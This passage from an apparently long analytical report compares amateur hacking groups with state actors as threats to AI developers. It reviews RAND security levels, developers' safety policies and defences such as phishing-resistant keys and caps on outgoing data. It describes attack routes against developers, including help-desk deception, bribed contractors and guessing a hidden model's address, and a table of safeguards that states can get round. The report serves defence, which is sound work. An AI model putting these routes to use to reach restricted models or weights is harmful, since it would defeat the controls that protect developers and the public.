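Anyone who makes this defence must also accept that RAND's scheme covers only a small part of what these groups do. RAND chose to leave out training data, source code and the misuse of legitimate access to a model. The people who used Claude Mythos Preview did not take its weights, so even a developer that had reached SL5 could have suffered the same incident.

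Getting hired is another example. RAND gives non-state attackers at most a 20% chance of getting a job, presumably one near the weights. A data-labelling job is much easier to get. The Next Web quotes Anthropic as admitting that many of the outside firms vetting its roughly 50,000 contractors "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors". CB-1 is Anthropic's label for the less demanding of its two weapons threats, in which someone with a basic technical education makes a known chemical or biological weapon.

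RAND tells companies to choose the class that fits best and adjust it where their attackers differ. For a group like Lapsus$, a company could sensibly assume OC2 ability in technical work and OC3 ability in anything that involves people. It would then need SL3's protections against insiders, even if it never expected an attack by ten professionals with a million dollars.

The budgets are also out of date. The operator who attacked online retailers in September 2026 spent about $25 per target on AI, so an OC1 budget of $1,000 would now pay for about 40 attempts. RAND marked deception, password guessing and all the AI-specific routes as attacks whose nature could change very quickly, but not the search for zero-days, which AI has since made much easier.

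### Research ideas are harder to lock up than weights

Two years later, RAND extended the scheme to "algorithmic insights", its term for the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) kept the five attacker classes and consulted 20 experts, mostly around a workshop in May 2025. They cite research showing that between 2012 and 2023 better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so a thief who obtained a few years of such improvements could save a great deal of money.

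A company can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but its ideas are also in code, documents, chat messages and researchers' heads. An important idea may also be very small. The workshop's participants thought an overheard phone call could have leaked the central idea of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. A weights file is large enough that a defender has some time to notice the copying, which isn't true of an idea this small.

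Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 routes. Six are new, including looking over someone's shoulder, drawing secrets out of people in conversation, and learning them from former employees. The experts considered several routes feasible even for OC1 attackers: exposed passwords, badly configured systems, deception, former employees and compromised outside software. These work mainly because defenders make mistakes, so the attacker's budget matters little.

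These findings fit the online groups better than the 2024 estimates do. In 2024, RAND gave amateurs at most a 20% chance of successfully tampering with outside code. By 2026, its experts considered compromised software feasible at every level. The poisoning of LiteLLM in March 2026, which led to the Mercor breach, suggests that the newer view is more accurate. But the two sets of estimates are not directly comparable, because the 2026 experts were judging a different asset and answered yes or no for each route before RAND converted their answers into scores.

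Protecting ideas also disrupts a company more than protecting weights. The main defence is to divide knowledge so that few people hold all of it, and at the top two levels this can include restricting how researchers travel and communicate. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that a company might reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and only level 2 for its ideas if it thinks attackers are more likely to target the weights. Programmes against disloyal staff begin at level 3, so this company's research would be most exposed to the insiders whom online groups try to recruit.

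### Anthropic's policy

In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, the attackers covered depend on what a model can do. If a model could help someone with a basic technical education make a known chemical or biological weapon, the developer should be able to argue convincingly that individuals and small teams can't use it or steal it for that purpose. This provision, which includes precautions against "opportunistic theft" of weights, is the one that most clearly covers online groups.

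Anthropic recommends stronger security for more capable models. For models that could replace scarce experts in developing new weapons, it recommends security roughly at RAND's SL4. It recommends the same level for models that could automate AI research, and names attackers backed by the strongest states among the threats to those models. It says their developers should also protect against malicious insiders with the highest level of access, including the chief executive.

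These are recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it can't promise to follow them alone, and its firm plans are more modest. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that earlier versions of the policy committed the company to pausing if it couldn't put adequate protections in place. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026, arguing that a careful developer who paused would fall behind less careful ones.

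Anthropic has also changed how it treats insiders. In May 2025 it excluded all "sophisticated insiders" from the threats covered by the security standard it then applied to its most capable models, according to its history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026). Previously it had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised. The new exclusion applied, broadly, to employees who could get access to systems that handle the weights. The standard would therefore not have required protection against theft by such an employee who had answered a Lapsus$ advert.

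Anthropic had two reasons for this. Few employees could steal a model, and the danger the company had in mind required many people to have an unguarded model, which was more likely if someone found a general way around the safeguards.

The second reason is sound if the thief is a spy who keeps the weights secret. It is weaker for an online group, which would probably publish the weights and give many people a model without safeguards. Running a very large model is expensive, which would limit how many people could use it, but users could rent the hardware or share the cost.

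The policy covers both the use of models and the theft of their weights, but only for the dangers it lists. According to ai.rud.is, hacking is not one of the policy's four threat models, although it drove more changes in Anthropic's August risk report than anything else. Anthropic withheld Mythos mainly because of its hacking ability, for which the policy had no threshold. The contractors' use of the model therefore came under the policy mostly because the biological filters were off.

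Anthropic does act on hacking risks outside these thresholds. In November 2026 it delayed a new model by six weeks, partly because its misuse filters were not good enough (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). It also limited its employees' use of a model while strengthening monitoring.

In the same announcement, Anthropic said that it had given outside evaluators, including the consultancy Accenture, "employee-like access" to its models. The FBI reportedly removed Accenture as a contractor in October over the breach of its jobs website, though that breach had no known connection to Accenture's AI work. Still, people with employee-like access are insiders for an attacker's purposes, so Anthropic's security also depends on their employer's.

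Some of Anthropic's recent work is aimed at much stronger opponents. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026 the company finished an automated system for finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters, with the aim of staying ahead of even state-sponsored teams. Better filters will also stop amateurs who try the public service, but they have no effect on an account where somebody has switched them off.

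### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the EU

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last rewritten in April 2025, sets two capability thresholds. OpenAI does not release a model that reaches "High" until the company has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches "Critical" also requires safeguards during development. The framework covers hacking as well as biological and chemical weapons, so a restricted model like Mythos would fall within its scope. It covers both theft and misuse by customers.

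It is less clear which thieves OpenAI expects to stop. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the 2025 version, describes the security appendix as mostly principles, such as having thorough threat models and trusting no device by default. These are good principles, but they could apply to defending against either a teenager or a foreign intelligence service.

In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document explaining how its practices match new legal requirements in California and the EU (OpenAI, 2026). The Preparedness Framework remained the foundation. OpenAI later introduced emergency safeguards as its models approached "Critical" hacking ability. Abdullahi, in *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, considered it an open question whether the next version of the framework would make these safeguards permanent.

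Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* relies on RAND most directly. The September 2025 version recommends a RAND security level for each dangerous capability, with SL2 for models that could greatly help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction and SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. These levels apply to theft of the weights, while separate safeguards deal with misuse of deployed models.

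Google's framework recommends SL2 for a model with dangerous hacking skills, but RAND leaves out insiders at that level. A developer could therefore meet the recommendation and still have no plan for an online group that bribes an employee. Google's actual security may well be much stronger, since the framework sets only a minimum.

The security part of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires each company that signs to state which attackers its security is meant to stop, rather than setting a RAND level. The list must include insiders, and also outsiders without state backing, so a company can't leave out online groups altogether. It can still decide how strong an opponent to prepare for. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all signed.

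The Code is also broader than RAND's scheme, because it covers unauthorised access to a model as well as theft and unauthorised release. Its detailed measures still concentrate on unreleased weights. They include background checks on contractors, but only on those who might reach the weights or the systems that control access to them. These checks would not normally cover a data labeller with a login to a restricted model.

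## Which defences stop them, and which also stop states?

The organisations that held out best against Lapsus$ and similar groups had mostly applied ordinary security measures thoroughly. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that they had several layers of controls, used an app or hardware device as the second login factor, monitored accounts so that they quickly noticed odd behaviour, and had practised responding to a break-in. They either repelled the attackers or recovered quickly with little lasting harm.

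The Board found that expensive security software on employees' computers did little against deception, and that advanced tools could not replace basics such as installing security patches.

Lapsus$ often listened in on its victims' security staff, so the prepared organisations had a separate channel for responders. Such a channel is cheap, but a company has to set it up in advance, because staff can't safely announce a new channel in a company chat that an intruder is reading. Some other victims realised during the attack that they didn't know which systems they could safely shut down. Another discovered that the attackers had deleted its detection software from its cloud, and afterwards it ran a backup.

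The Board could not tell which of these measures made the difference. A company that rehearses for break-ins probably does many other things well too.

### How much a second factor helps

The best figures for a single safeguard are for multi-factor authentication (MFA). In *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, Meyer, Burt and colleagues (2023) estimated that attackers took over about 1% of business accounts without MFA on Microsoft's login service between April and September 2022, and 0.008% of those with it, a reduction of 99.2%. They extrapolated from a sample of suspicious accounts that specialists had checked by hand.

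All six researchers worked for Microsoft, which sells the service. Companies also chose whether to use MFA, and those that did may have been more careful in other ways. A second test partly avoids this problem, because it covers only accounts that attackers had tried to enter with a leaked password. Among 7,861 such accounts, MFA stopped 98.6% of the attacks. Codes sent by text failed 1.66% of the time, and Microsoft's app about 1%.

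These figures probably make MFA look better than it is against an online group. Many people who try a leaked password will give up when the site asks for a second factor, but Scattered Spider's callers don't. In a 2019 Google study of consumer accounts, which Meyer and colleagues cite, login checks stopped all the automated attacks and 96% of bulk phishing, but only 76% of the targeted attacks. Even at 1.44%, the overall failure rate in the leaked-password test, someone with the passwords of 100 employees would have a 77% chance of getting into at least one account, assuming the outcomes are independent.

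The Board found that hardware keys held up best against the groups it studied, though Meyer and colleagues did not report results for these keys. Number matching, in which the employee types a number from the login screen into a phone app, also helped some organisations. It prevents employees from approving a prompt while half asleep, but a caller posing as the help desk can still read the number out to them.

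The Board urged companies to stop using text and voice codes and, eventually, passwords. It also wanted employees to use their key again for each sensitive action, such as opening a protected customer record. This would stop an intruder with a stolen cookie at the first such action. Websites could also replace cookies automatically, perhaps every hour, or tie each one to a single device so that a stolen copy wouldn't work elsewhere.

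A hardware key costs a few tens of dollars, and each employee needs a spare. Making old software accept the keys and changing how people work usually costs more. The US agencies CISA and NSA published guidance in October 2023 on the technical gaps that slow adoption, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *2023 Year in Review*.

### Resets and locked-out staff

A company that makes its logins harder to steal gives attackers more reason to target account recovery. *We've Disabled MFA for You* (2023) describes a test of account recovery on 71 websites. Many let the researchers turn off MFA if they controlled the account's email address. The test covered websites rather than company help desks, but a help desk that replaces hardware keys too easily has the same weakness.

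One organisation that spoke to the Board began checking employees' identities by video before a reset. This is much better than asking for a date of birth, though deepfakes have made it less reliable. A company can also have the employee's manager confirm the request from the manager's own account, or require a visit to an office. Calling back the number on file is weaker because the attacker may have taken it over. Whatever the check, the help desk's software should count failed requests for each employee and block further resets after two or three, which might have stopped the attackers at Transport for London.

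Forged emergency data requests need a similar fix. The Board suggested that police sign their requests digitally. If the signing key is on a separate device, someone who has only hacked a police mailbox can't produce the signature.

Stricter identity checks also lock out real employees. If each of a company's 5,000 employees loses access for three hours once a year, the company loses 15,000 hours, or about a year's full-time work by eight people. Some employees will find it harder than others to regain access. A traveller whose bag is stolen may lose phone, key and passport together, and a remote worker may live far from any office. Managers will want exceptions for such people, but an impostor can easily claim to be a stranded executive.

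Employees who keep a spare key at home can avoid many of these resets. For the rest, a company can give the locked-out employee a temporary account with email and little else, and restore full access only after a proper check. Engineers who handle emergencies need something faster, such as an emergency account whose key stays in a safe and whose use alerts the security team.

### Telephone companies

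The Board wanted phone companies to treat a SIM swap as a sensitive transaction. Customers should be able to lock their numbers, and strong identity checks should be the default. If a customer lacks good identification, the company could delay the swap for up to 24 hours and warn the account holder. Employees should have to pass a strong login check before each swap. Companies should also count fraudulent swaps by shop and stop working with shops that ignore the problem.

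Customers who are homeless or escaping domestic violence may urgently need a working phone but lack the documents these rules require. The Board suggested photographing such customers instead, which might deter criminals but would create another sensitive record to protect.

In November 2023 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US phone companies, adopted rules for SIM changes and number transfers. The rules require identity checks, customer notices, account locks and staff training, and cover prepaid service and resellers, according to a law firm's summary, *new rules for sim change and number port out requests* (2023). The official text, FCC (2023), delayed several of the rules indefinitely. In July 2024 the FCC postponed compliance with all of them until the White House budget office had reviewed their paperwork requirements (tlp.law, *FCC Amends SIM Swapping/Port-Out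 Fraud Compliance Date*, 2024). The privacy group EPIC had asked the FCC to avoid delay and to make carriers report fraud, which the Board had also recommended.

Carriers can act without waiting for the rules. T-Mobile said in November 2026 that successful SIM swaps against its customers had fallen by more than 99% since 2022 (Keverenge, 2026, *T-Mobile says it's winning the fight against SIM swap attacks*). Phishing of staff logins succeeded 99% less often, although attempted intrusions rose 37% over a recent 12-month period. The company credits identity checks and locks on numbers, among other measures (EconoTimes, 2026, *T-Mobile Reports More Than 99% Fewer Successful Customer SIM-Swap Attacks*).

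These are T-Mobile's own figures, and it has reason to publish good ones. Earlier in 2026 it paid $33 million over a SIM swap that cost a customer $38 million in cryptocurrency. Even if the true reduction were 90%, it would be a large improvement, made while attackers were trying harder. An AI company can protect itself more reliably by not using text codes at all.

### Devices and contractors

A company that manages its employees' laptops can give each one a digital certificate and refuse logins from any other machine. An attacker with a stolen password and a valid code then can't log in from their own computer. After the attacks, one organisation required this for all its internal systems and blocked outside remote-support programs. Letting staff use their own computers is cheaper, but the Board found that attackers had got into companies through employees' personal devices and accounts.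 Certificates don't help if the attacker controls the managed laptop.

Contractors need the same protection, and the Board thought clients should write it into their contracts. For sensitive work, the contractor's staff might use the client's laptops. The contract should also assign responsibilities for responding to a break-in, and the two companies should rehearse the response together. These requirements raise the price, and a small supplier may not be able to meet them. A client can reduce the cost by reserving the strictest terms for contractors with access to something valuable.

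Contractors should also have access only to what their current task requires. Someone has to define each task and remove the access afterwards, and a support case takes longer if it turns out to need more access. Companies often don't remove access because nobody complains about having too much. Access that expires automatically avoids this, though it annoys some contractors whose work takes longer than planned.

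One company that spoke to the Board let its customers receive an alert whenever support staff opened their information. An AI developer could do this for stored conversations. A user who hadn't asked for help would have good reason to report the alert, and a bribed support worker would have trouble stopping them.

In September 2023 the White House proposed that federal contractors report break-ins quickly to CISA and give the FBI access. The Board listed this proposal among the results of its review. The proposal would not cover an AI company's data-labelling supplier unless that supplier also worked for the government.

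### Monitoring employees

Access limits can't stop a bribed employee from copying files they need for their job. Monitoring software might, because it learns what each employee usually opens and alerts the security team to anything unusual, such as a large download at night.

Nearly all of these alerts will be false. If a company has 5,000 employees and its software wrongly flags one in a thousand each working day, it will have five false alarms a day, or more than a thousand a year, and perhaps one real thief. Treating every flagged employee as a suspect will do a lot of harm, but investigators who get used to false alarms may dismiss the thief.

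Monitoring employees' searches and messages can also reveal things their employer should not know, such as an illness, a job application or plans to form a union. AI developers' staff who want to warn a regulator about an unsafe model are less likely to do so if the company reads everything they write. The records are also a new target for thieves, who could use them for blackmail.

A company can avoid much of this by recording who opens sensitive systems and how much they copy, without reading private messages. It can hide names until an alert looks serious, require approval from someone outside the employee's management to reveal them, and delete old records. This approach would miss some early signs of trouble, but it would have caught Jack Teixeira's hundreds of searches for documents unrelated to his job.

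Training is less intrusive. After one organisation ran a campaign for almost 100,000 employees and contractors, they reported more incidents and got much better at spotting simulated phishing. Simulated phishing is probably easier to spot than a patient caller, so another company trains its support agents by having people call and try to deceive them.

### Young offenders

The Board wanted programmes that steer young hackers away from crime and a better link between federal and state prosecutors. The FBI often investigates large hacking groups, but federal law sends most cases against minors to state courts. State prosecutors may lack the money and expertise to continue these cases, so the Board asked Congress to look for ways to ensure that they reach court.

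Neither idea appears among the results in the Board's 2023 review. The Board lost its members in January 2025, so it could not report on later progress. A company can't fix this itself, but it can help by reporting attacks promptly. One victim's report through its local FBI office led to an arrest abroad.

### Restricted models

Everyone who uses a restricted model should have an account in their own name. If people share an account, the developer can't tell who made a request or cut off one person without cutting off the rest. Some legitimate use is automated, such as a partner's program that checks code overnight. Each such program should have its own key, with an expiry date and a named employee responsible for it.

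Claude Mythos Preview apparently lacked an adequate check on whether the account making each request was allowed to use that model. Such a check should refuse any account that nobody has explicitly approved, so that a new model starts with no users. It would also limit the API key that Anthropic says its contractors obtained, if the key worked only for their assigned models.

A developer that records requests for models that don't exist may also notice people trying to guess a hidden model's address before they succeed. Nobody has a good reason to request a nonexistent model, although some requests will be typing mistakes. Recording them takes little effort.

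Usage reviews have to include suppliers' platforms, since the contractors used Mythos through one. With a few dozen partner organisations, staff could check each account's activity daily. They should be careful with the content, because a partner that uses a model to find flaws in its own software will send the developer details of flaws it hasn't fixed. As with outside evaluators, records of devices, times and volumes will often be enough.

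These measures don't stop an authorised user from typing in a friend's requests, but they let the developer identify the user and end their access, and they prevent the friend from carrying on alone.

### Model weights

RAND pointed out that most uses of a model do not require open access to its weights, so a company can let staff use the model through software that prevents them from copying the weights. A researcher can send a question or start a training job and receive the results. Researchers who study the weights directly are an exception, but they can do their analysis on the guarded servers. This will slow them down, and companies will be tempted to exempt their best researchers.

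Copying the file should then require two people. The system has to enforce this, so that neither person's login is enough by itself, and the second person should see where the copy is going. Such requests need to be rare, because an engineer who approves ten a day will stop reading them. The rule can also cause delays in an emergency, when someone may have to wake a colleague before moving a model off failing servers.

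A cap on outgoing data helps because a model's weights are much larger than the text it produces. If a cluster of servers can send only 10 megabits a second, copying a two-terabyte model takes about 18 days. The same connection can carry roughly 300,000 tokens, or word fragments, a second. A busy service needs more than that, and images and video need far more, so the cap can't always be this tight. But a large developer runs many clusters and can cap each one separately. Changing a cap should also require two people, or an intruder with one administrator's account could raise it.

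An online group in a hurry is unlikely to wait 18 days, but a state actor might. The developer therefore also needs an alarm for slow, steady copying.

### What a state can get round

| Safeguard | Effect on a state actor | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing-resistant keys | Hinder | Stolen passwords stop working, so it needs another way in |
| Access limited to the task | Hinders | Each hijacked account is worth less |
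| Authorisation checked at the model | Hinders | A login for one model doesn't open another |
| Two people to copy weights | Hinders | It has to recruit or hack both, or break the system that enforces the rule |
| Cap on outgoing data | Hinders, less if it is patient | It can copy slowly |
| Identity checks before a reset | Can get round | It can forge documents or avoid the help desk |
| Company-managed devices | Can get round | It can infect the device |
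| Monitoring of employees | Can get round | A trained agent can copy a little at a time |
| Contract terms | Can get round | A contractor can't report an intrusion it hasn't noticed |
| Inspection of chips and servers for tampering | Needed only against states | Online groups have easier routes |
| Isolation against unknown software flaws | Needed mainly against states | Online groups have begun to use zero-days |
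| Repeated deep vetting for long-term agents | Needed only against states | It takes years and a salary to place one |

States use the easy routes too. In January 2024 Microsoft disclosed that Russian state hackers had reached its executives' email after guessing the password of an old test account, which had no MFA. The Board also warned that states were copying the attacks on outsourcing contractors. A company that closes these routes to teenagers therefore also makes spying harder for states.

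But a state can often avoid the login. In the 2023 intrusion into Microsoft's Exchange Online, hackers linked to China obtained one of Microsoft's signing keys and used it to forge proof that they had already logged in, so the victims' second factors did not stop them. Defending against this means protecting the login system itself, for example by keeping signing keys in hardware that will not release them and replacing the keys regularly.

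The zero-day row is the least settled. ShinyHunters has already used a zero-day, and AI is making unknown flaws easier to find, so isolating the most valuable systems may soon be a defence against online groups as well as states. An AI developer can keep the weights of unreleased models on a separate network, but it can't fully isolate models that customers use over the internet.

Hardware tampering and long-term spies are more likely to remain threats that only states pose. Inspecting every server, or repeatedly investigating employees' finances and families, is expensive and intrusive. Named accounts and narrow access cost much less and are more effective against a member of an online group who takes a contractor's job for a few weeks.

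## How should these groups be weighed against state actors?

Safeguards cost money and slow people down, so an AI developer has to decide which attackers to plan for first. Most people who write about AI security put states first, for good reasons that nonetheless apply much better to a model's weights than to a customer database.

### The case for putting states first

A count of known incidents makes states look less dangerous than they are, because state hackers can wait and keep quiet, while amateur groups announce their break-ins and sometimes exaggerate them. According to RAND, most intrusions by advanced attackers go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of well-funded state attacks they knew of had never become public.

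A state may also spend less on each attack than its victims expect. RAND gives the example of a Chrome browser flaw that might cost $500,000 to buy or find. A state that already has the flaw for other purposes can use it against one more company at little extra cost, even though that company may have concluded that nobody would pay that much to read its files.

An online group can blackmail an engineer, but only a government can arrest her on a visit home or stop her parents from leaving the country. RAND warns that weights are significantly harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services use such powers domestically.

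Limited computing power is a weaker reason to discount these groups than it first seems, because running a model costs far less than training one. In 2024 RAND put the cost of running a leading model at under half a cent per thousand tokens, so $5 would pay for about 750,000 words. Training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A criminal who could rent the right chips could therefore afford to use a stolen model, though a state could do much more with it, such as running thousands of copies at once to look for software flaws.

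On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both at or just below RAND's security level 3, which should stop criminal gangs and insiders but not states. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), a summary of the story, quotes Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, as saying they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems.

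The objection to the exact level is fair, but in its August risk report Anthropic described state attackers with new chains of zero-days as "out of scope" for its current safeguards and conceded that no frontier developer was secure enough. Rosen's remark is also a reason to worry about amateurs, because a company that falls short of level 3 may have gaps in its defenses against bribed employees too.

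States have attacked technology companies. In January 2010 Google disclosed the theft of some of its intellectual property in an attack from China, and RAND cites a report that the intruders could have altered Google's source code. North Korea's thefts are larger than any by the online groups. *Lazarus Doesn't Need AGI*, a blog post by the security firm Recorded Future, describes how North Korean hackers spent months targeting one system administrator at a company that supplied the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. In February 2025 they stole about $1.5 billion, roughly 13 times the $115 million in ransoms attributed to Scattered Spider. An international monitoring team counted $2.8 billion in North Korean thefts from cryptocurrency companies between January 2024 and September 2025.

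There is much less public evidence of states attacking AI developers. In a joint advisory on distillation in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of training their models on billions of tokens from American models. The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of this. But the accused were companies, and they collected the models' answers through subscriptions, resellers and proxies, which doesn't require stealing weights.

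There appears to be no public case of a state stealing a leading model's weights. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because state attacks rarely become public and the public record would look much the same either way. For the same reason, the secrecy of state attacks isn't evidence that such a theft has happened.

### The case for moving amateurs up

Few people would argue that teenagers are more dangerous than China's intelligence services. A more reasonable claim is that developers rank them too low.

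The people known to have obtained developers' weights or restricted models without permission include hobbyists, criminals, contractors and a customer's employee. People who boast or get caught are overrepresented in that list. But a developer trying to prevent the next incident should start with the routes people have already used.

Amateurs can also try far more often. The operator who used AI agents against online retailers in September 2026 launched 105 attacks in six days. RAND estimates somewhat more than 100 standard operations a year for one of the strongest states. A state's operation is much more thorough, so the counts aren't directly comparable, but a developer's help desk will probably hear from many more amateurs than spies.

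The threat of prison is a weak deterrent for both amateur and state hackers. Young amateurs tend to discount a sentence that may come years later, and state hackers who stay in their own country rarely face one. Other governments can still put pressure on a state by threatening its trade, alliances and secrets, but they can't effectively sanction a collective that organizes in chat channels and often changes its name.

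Zero-days used to be a clearer sign of a state actor. The Hacker News' *ShinyHunters Claims FBI Breach* (2026) reports that ShinyHunters exploited a flaw in Oracle's PeopleSoft software in June 2026 and said it had used a new zero-day to get into the FBI's jobs website that September. The zero-day claim is doubtful because Reuters' sources described the website's PeopleSoft system as unpatched, which suggests a fix existed. But Sekoia lists a PeopleSoft zero-day among the group's methods, so groups without state backing can evidently get one.

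Riley's *Anthropic says AI now lets lone operators run state-level hacking campaigns* (2026) reports a claim that, if true, would further narrow the gap between these groups and state actors. So far there is better evidence that AI helps lone operators work quickly than that it helps them stay hidden, and staying hidden is what makes state hackers so hard to deal with.

### A public leak compared with a secret theft

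Amateur groups tend to publish what they steal, while states tend to keep it secret. If a group posts a model's weights online, every government, criminal gang and rival company can download them, including any state that was planning to steal them. A leak therefore does much of the harm of a state theft, plus any harm done by others who download the weights.

When a state steals weights in secret, its rivals don't have the model and its victims don't know they should prepare. A leak would give it neither advantage. Software makers could use the leaked model to find and fix flaws in their products, and the developer could warn people about what it can do. If the theft stays secret, they may carry on as if only trusted partners had the model.

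Whether a leak by amateurs or a theft by a state is worse depends on what the model is good at. For hacking, much of a leak's extra harm would come early, because open-weight models are only about six or seven months behind the best closed ones. Thousands of criminals would get the model's hacking abilities half a year sooner. A state could use the same half-year to collect zero-days and hide inside networks, and it could keep both advantages long after the stolen model was out of date.

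For biological weapons, a leak is probably worse than theft by a government. A government that wants such a weapon can hire biologists, so the model adds less to what it can do. The main danger from a leak is that one of many users wants to kill people and lacks the expertise to make a weapon alone. To illustrate with invented numbers, if 100,000 people could use the model and each had a one-in-a-million chance of trying to make a weapon with it, there would be about a one in ten chance that at least one of them tried.

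Whether amateur groups or state actors pose the greater threat to AI research depends on which rivals are the concern. A secret theft could give one country a lead that nobody else knows about, while a leak would help all of the developer's competitors, including domestic ones.

None of this applies directly to a stolen login, because the model stays on the developer's computers. The members of the Discord group who used Claude Mythos Preview said they built simple websites with it, and they had no model file to post. A state with the same two weeks of access would probably have looked for software flaws, and it would have kept any it found after Anthropic cancelled the login.

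### If hobbyists got in, had a state already done so?

David Lindner, the security chief who thought a Mythos leak was bound to happen, also told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random Discord forum had got access, the model had "already been breached by China", but he gave no evidence of such a breach.

The Cyber Safety Review Board made a similar but sounder argument when it asked how companies that juveniles had breached could expect to withstand states. Its argument is sounder because it concerns what states could do. A help desk that resets a password for a persuasive teenager would also reset it for a persuasive spy, though this doesn't show that a spy has tried.

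For Lindner to be right, China would have had to want access to Mythos, find a way to get it, and use it in the two weeks between the launch and his interview. China very probably wanted the model, but it is unknown whether it had a well-placed contractor or another route. Anthropic traced the misuse it found to a few workers at its suppliers, which is some evidence that no state used the same route, though a state could have used a different one.

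The Discord group's success should still make state access seem more likely, because it showed that the controls were weak. How much more likely depends on how strongly the two kinds of break-in are correlated. Suppose someone had put the chance of state access at 20% before hearing about the group, and that hobbyists are twice as likely to get in where a state has got in as where none has. The news should then raise the estimate to 33%. To reach 90%, hobbyists would have to be 36 times as likely to get in. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how strong the correlation would have to be to justify Lindner's confidence.

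Recorded Future's more careful version of the argument treats the Mythos incident as a preview of how North Korea could reach a restricted model, even if hobbyists were responsible this time. North Korea already gets its workers hired under false identities, and Recorded Future argues that it would need only a 20 to 30% gain in productivity from such a model. This shows that North Korea has a motive and a suitable method, but it isn't evidence that the country has used a restricted model.

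A developer that catches hobbyists should assume that others could have found the same way in. It should search its records for anyone else who used that route, back to when it first opened. The effort is small compared with the harm of missing a spy, so the search is worth doing even if the chance that a spy used the route is closer to 20% than 90%.

### A worked example with invented numbers

One way to compare the two threats is to multiply the number of attempts in a year by the chance that each succeeds and the harm from each success. The inputs in this table are invented. The asset is access to a restricted model, and harm can be measured in any unit, such as millions of dollars, as long as it is the same for both attackers.

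| Attacker | Attempts a year | Chance of success | Harm per success | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | 50 | 2% | 10 | 10 |
| States | 2 | 30% | 30 | 18 |
| Amateurs, after better login | 50 | 0.2% | 10 | 1 |
| States, after better login | 2 | 25% | 30 | 15 |

States are the larger risk both before and after the better login is added. The login reduces the total loss by 12, from 28 to 16, and 9 of that 12 comes from stopping amateurs. A developer could therefore believe that states are more dangerous and still find that the best first purchase is a defence that mostly stops amateurs.

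The login helps less against states because a state that can't steal a password will look for another way in, while an online group is more likely to move on to another company. Suppose the developer instead paid for deep background checks on every contractor, and these halved the states' 30% without affecting amateurs. The checks would save 9, less than the login does, and would probably cost far more.

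Once the company has the better login, nearly all its remaining risk comes from states, and spending more on stopping amateurs could save at most 1. A developer that has already done the basics well should therefore care more about states than one that hasn't.

The ranking changes easily with the inputs. If AI lets amateurs make 500 attempts instead of 50, the expected loss from amateurs before the better login is 100, compared with 18 from states. If states succeed 10% of the time instead of 30%, the expected loss from states falls to 6 and amateurs rank first. If states still succeed 30% of the time but make ten attempts a year instead of two, the expected loss from states rises to 90.

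For model weights, suppose amateurs make the same 50 attempts a year but succeed only 0.01% of the time, while states make two attempts a year and succeed 10% of the time. Amateurs would then steal the weights about once in 200 years and states about once in five. The two risks would be equal only if a public leak by amateurs did 40 times as much harm as a secret state theft. That seems unlikely for a model whose main danger is hacking, but it is harder to rule out for one that could help people make biological weapons.

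The 0.01% is probably the least reliable number in the example. No online group is publicly known to have stolen a leading closed model, but nobody knows how many have tried. As a rule of thumb, it takes about 30,000 attempts without a success to be 95% confident that the chance is no higher than 0.01%. At 50 attempts a year, that would take 600 years. If the chance were 0.1%, a leak would need to do only four times as much harm as a state theft to count equally.

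Estimates for state actors are nearly as uncertain as those for amateur collectives, since most state attempts are secret. Harm is hard to estimate for both, because the leading models that have leaked, Meta's LLaMA and arguably Mistral's, were far weaker than today's, and no government has announced that it is using a stolen model. A developer can at least better estimate how often attacks are attempted by counting suspicious calls to its help desk and failed attempts to reach its restricted models.

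The calculation also counts each success separately, although a later theft of a model's weights adds little harm once one group has published them. Because it is an average, it doesn't show how bad the worst case could be. A developer may reasonably pay extra to avoid a rare disaster, which usually means spending more on protecting weights.

### Where states and online groups overlap

Amateur groups and state actors sometimes overlap, so they can't always be compared as separate threats. In September 2025, Dutch police arrested two 17-year-old boys on suspicion of spying. One boy's father told a newspaper that pro-Russian hackers had recruited them on Telegram, according to The Record. He said the police accused them of carrying a device that detects Wi-Fi networks past the headquarters of Europol and Eurojust and several embassies in The Hague. Prosecutors said the arrests involved laws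 on state-sponsored interference but would not confirm a pro-Russian link, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Dutch Authorities Arrest Teens in Foreign Interference Case*. The evidence for who recruited the boys is therefore mostly the father's account.

Using teenagers for espionage would make sense for Russia. In 2018 the Dutch caught four Russian military intelligence officers trying to break into the Wi-Fi of the international chemical weapons watchdog in The Hague. Uren (2025), in *The Cyberespionage Gig Economy*, doubts that teenagers could replace such officers, but points out that they are cheaper, less risky to use and good enough for some tasks, such as mapping the networks around a building before skilled hackers attack it from Russia. The practice seems to have spread since. The Irish Times' *Teenagers enlisted as agents of mayhem by Russia and Iran* (2026) describes Russia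 and Iran recruiting minors for hostile acts in Europe.

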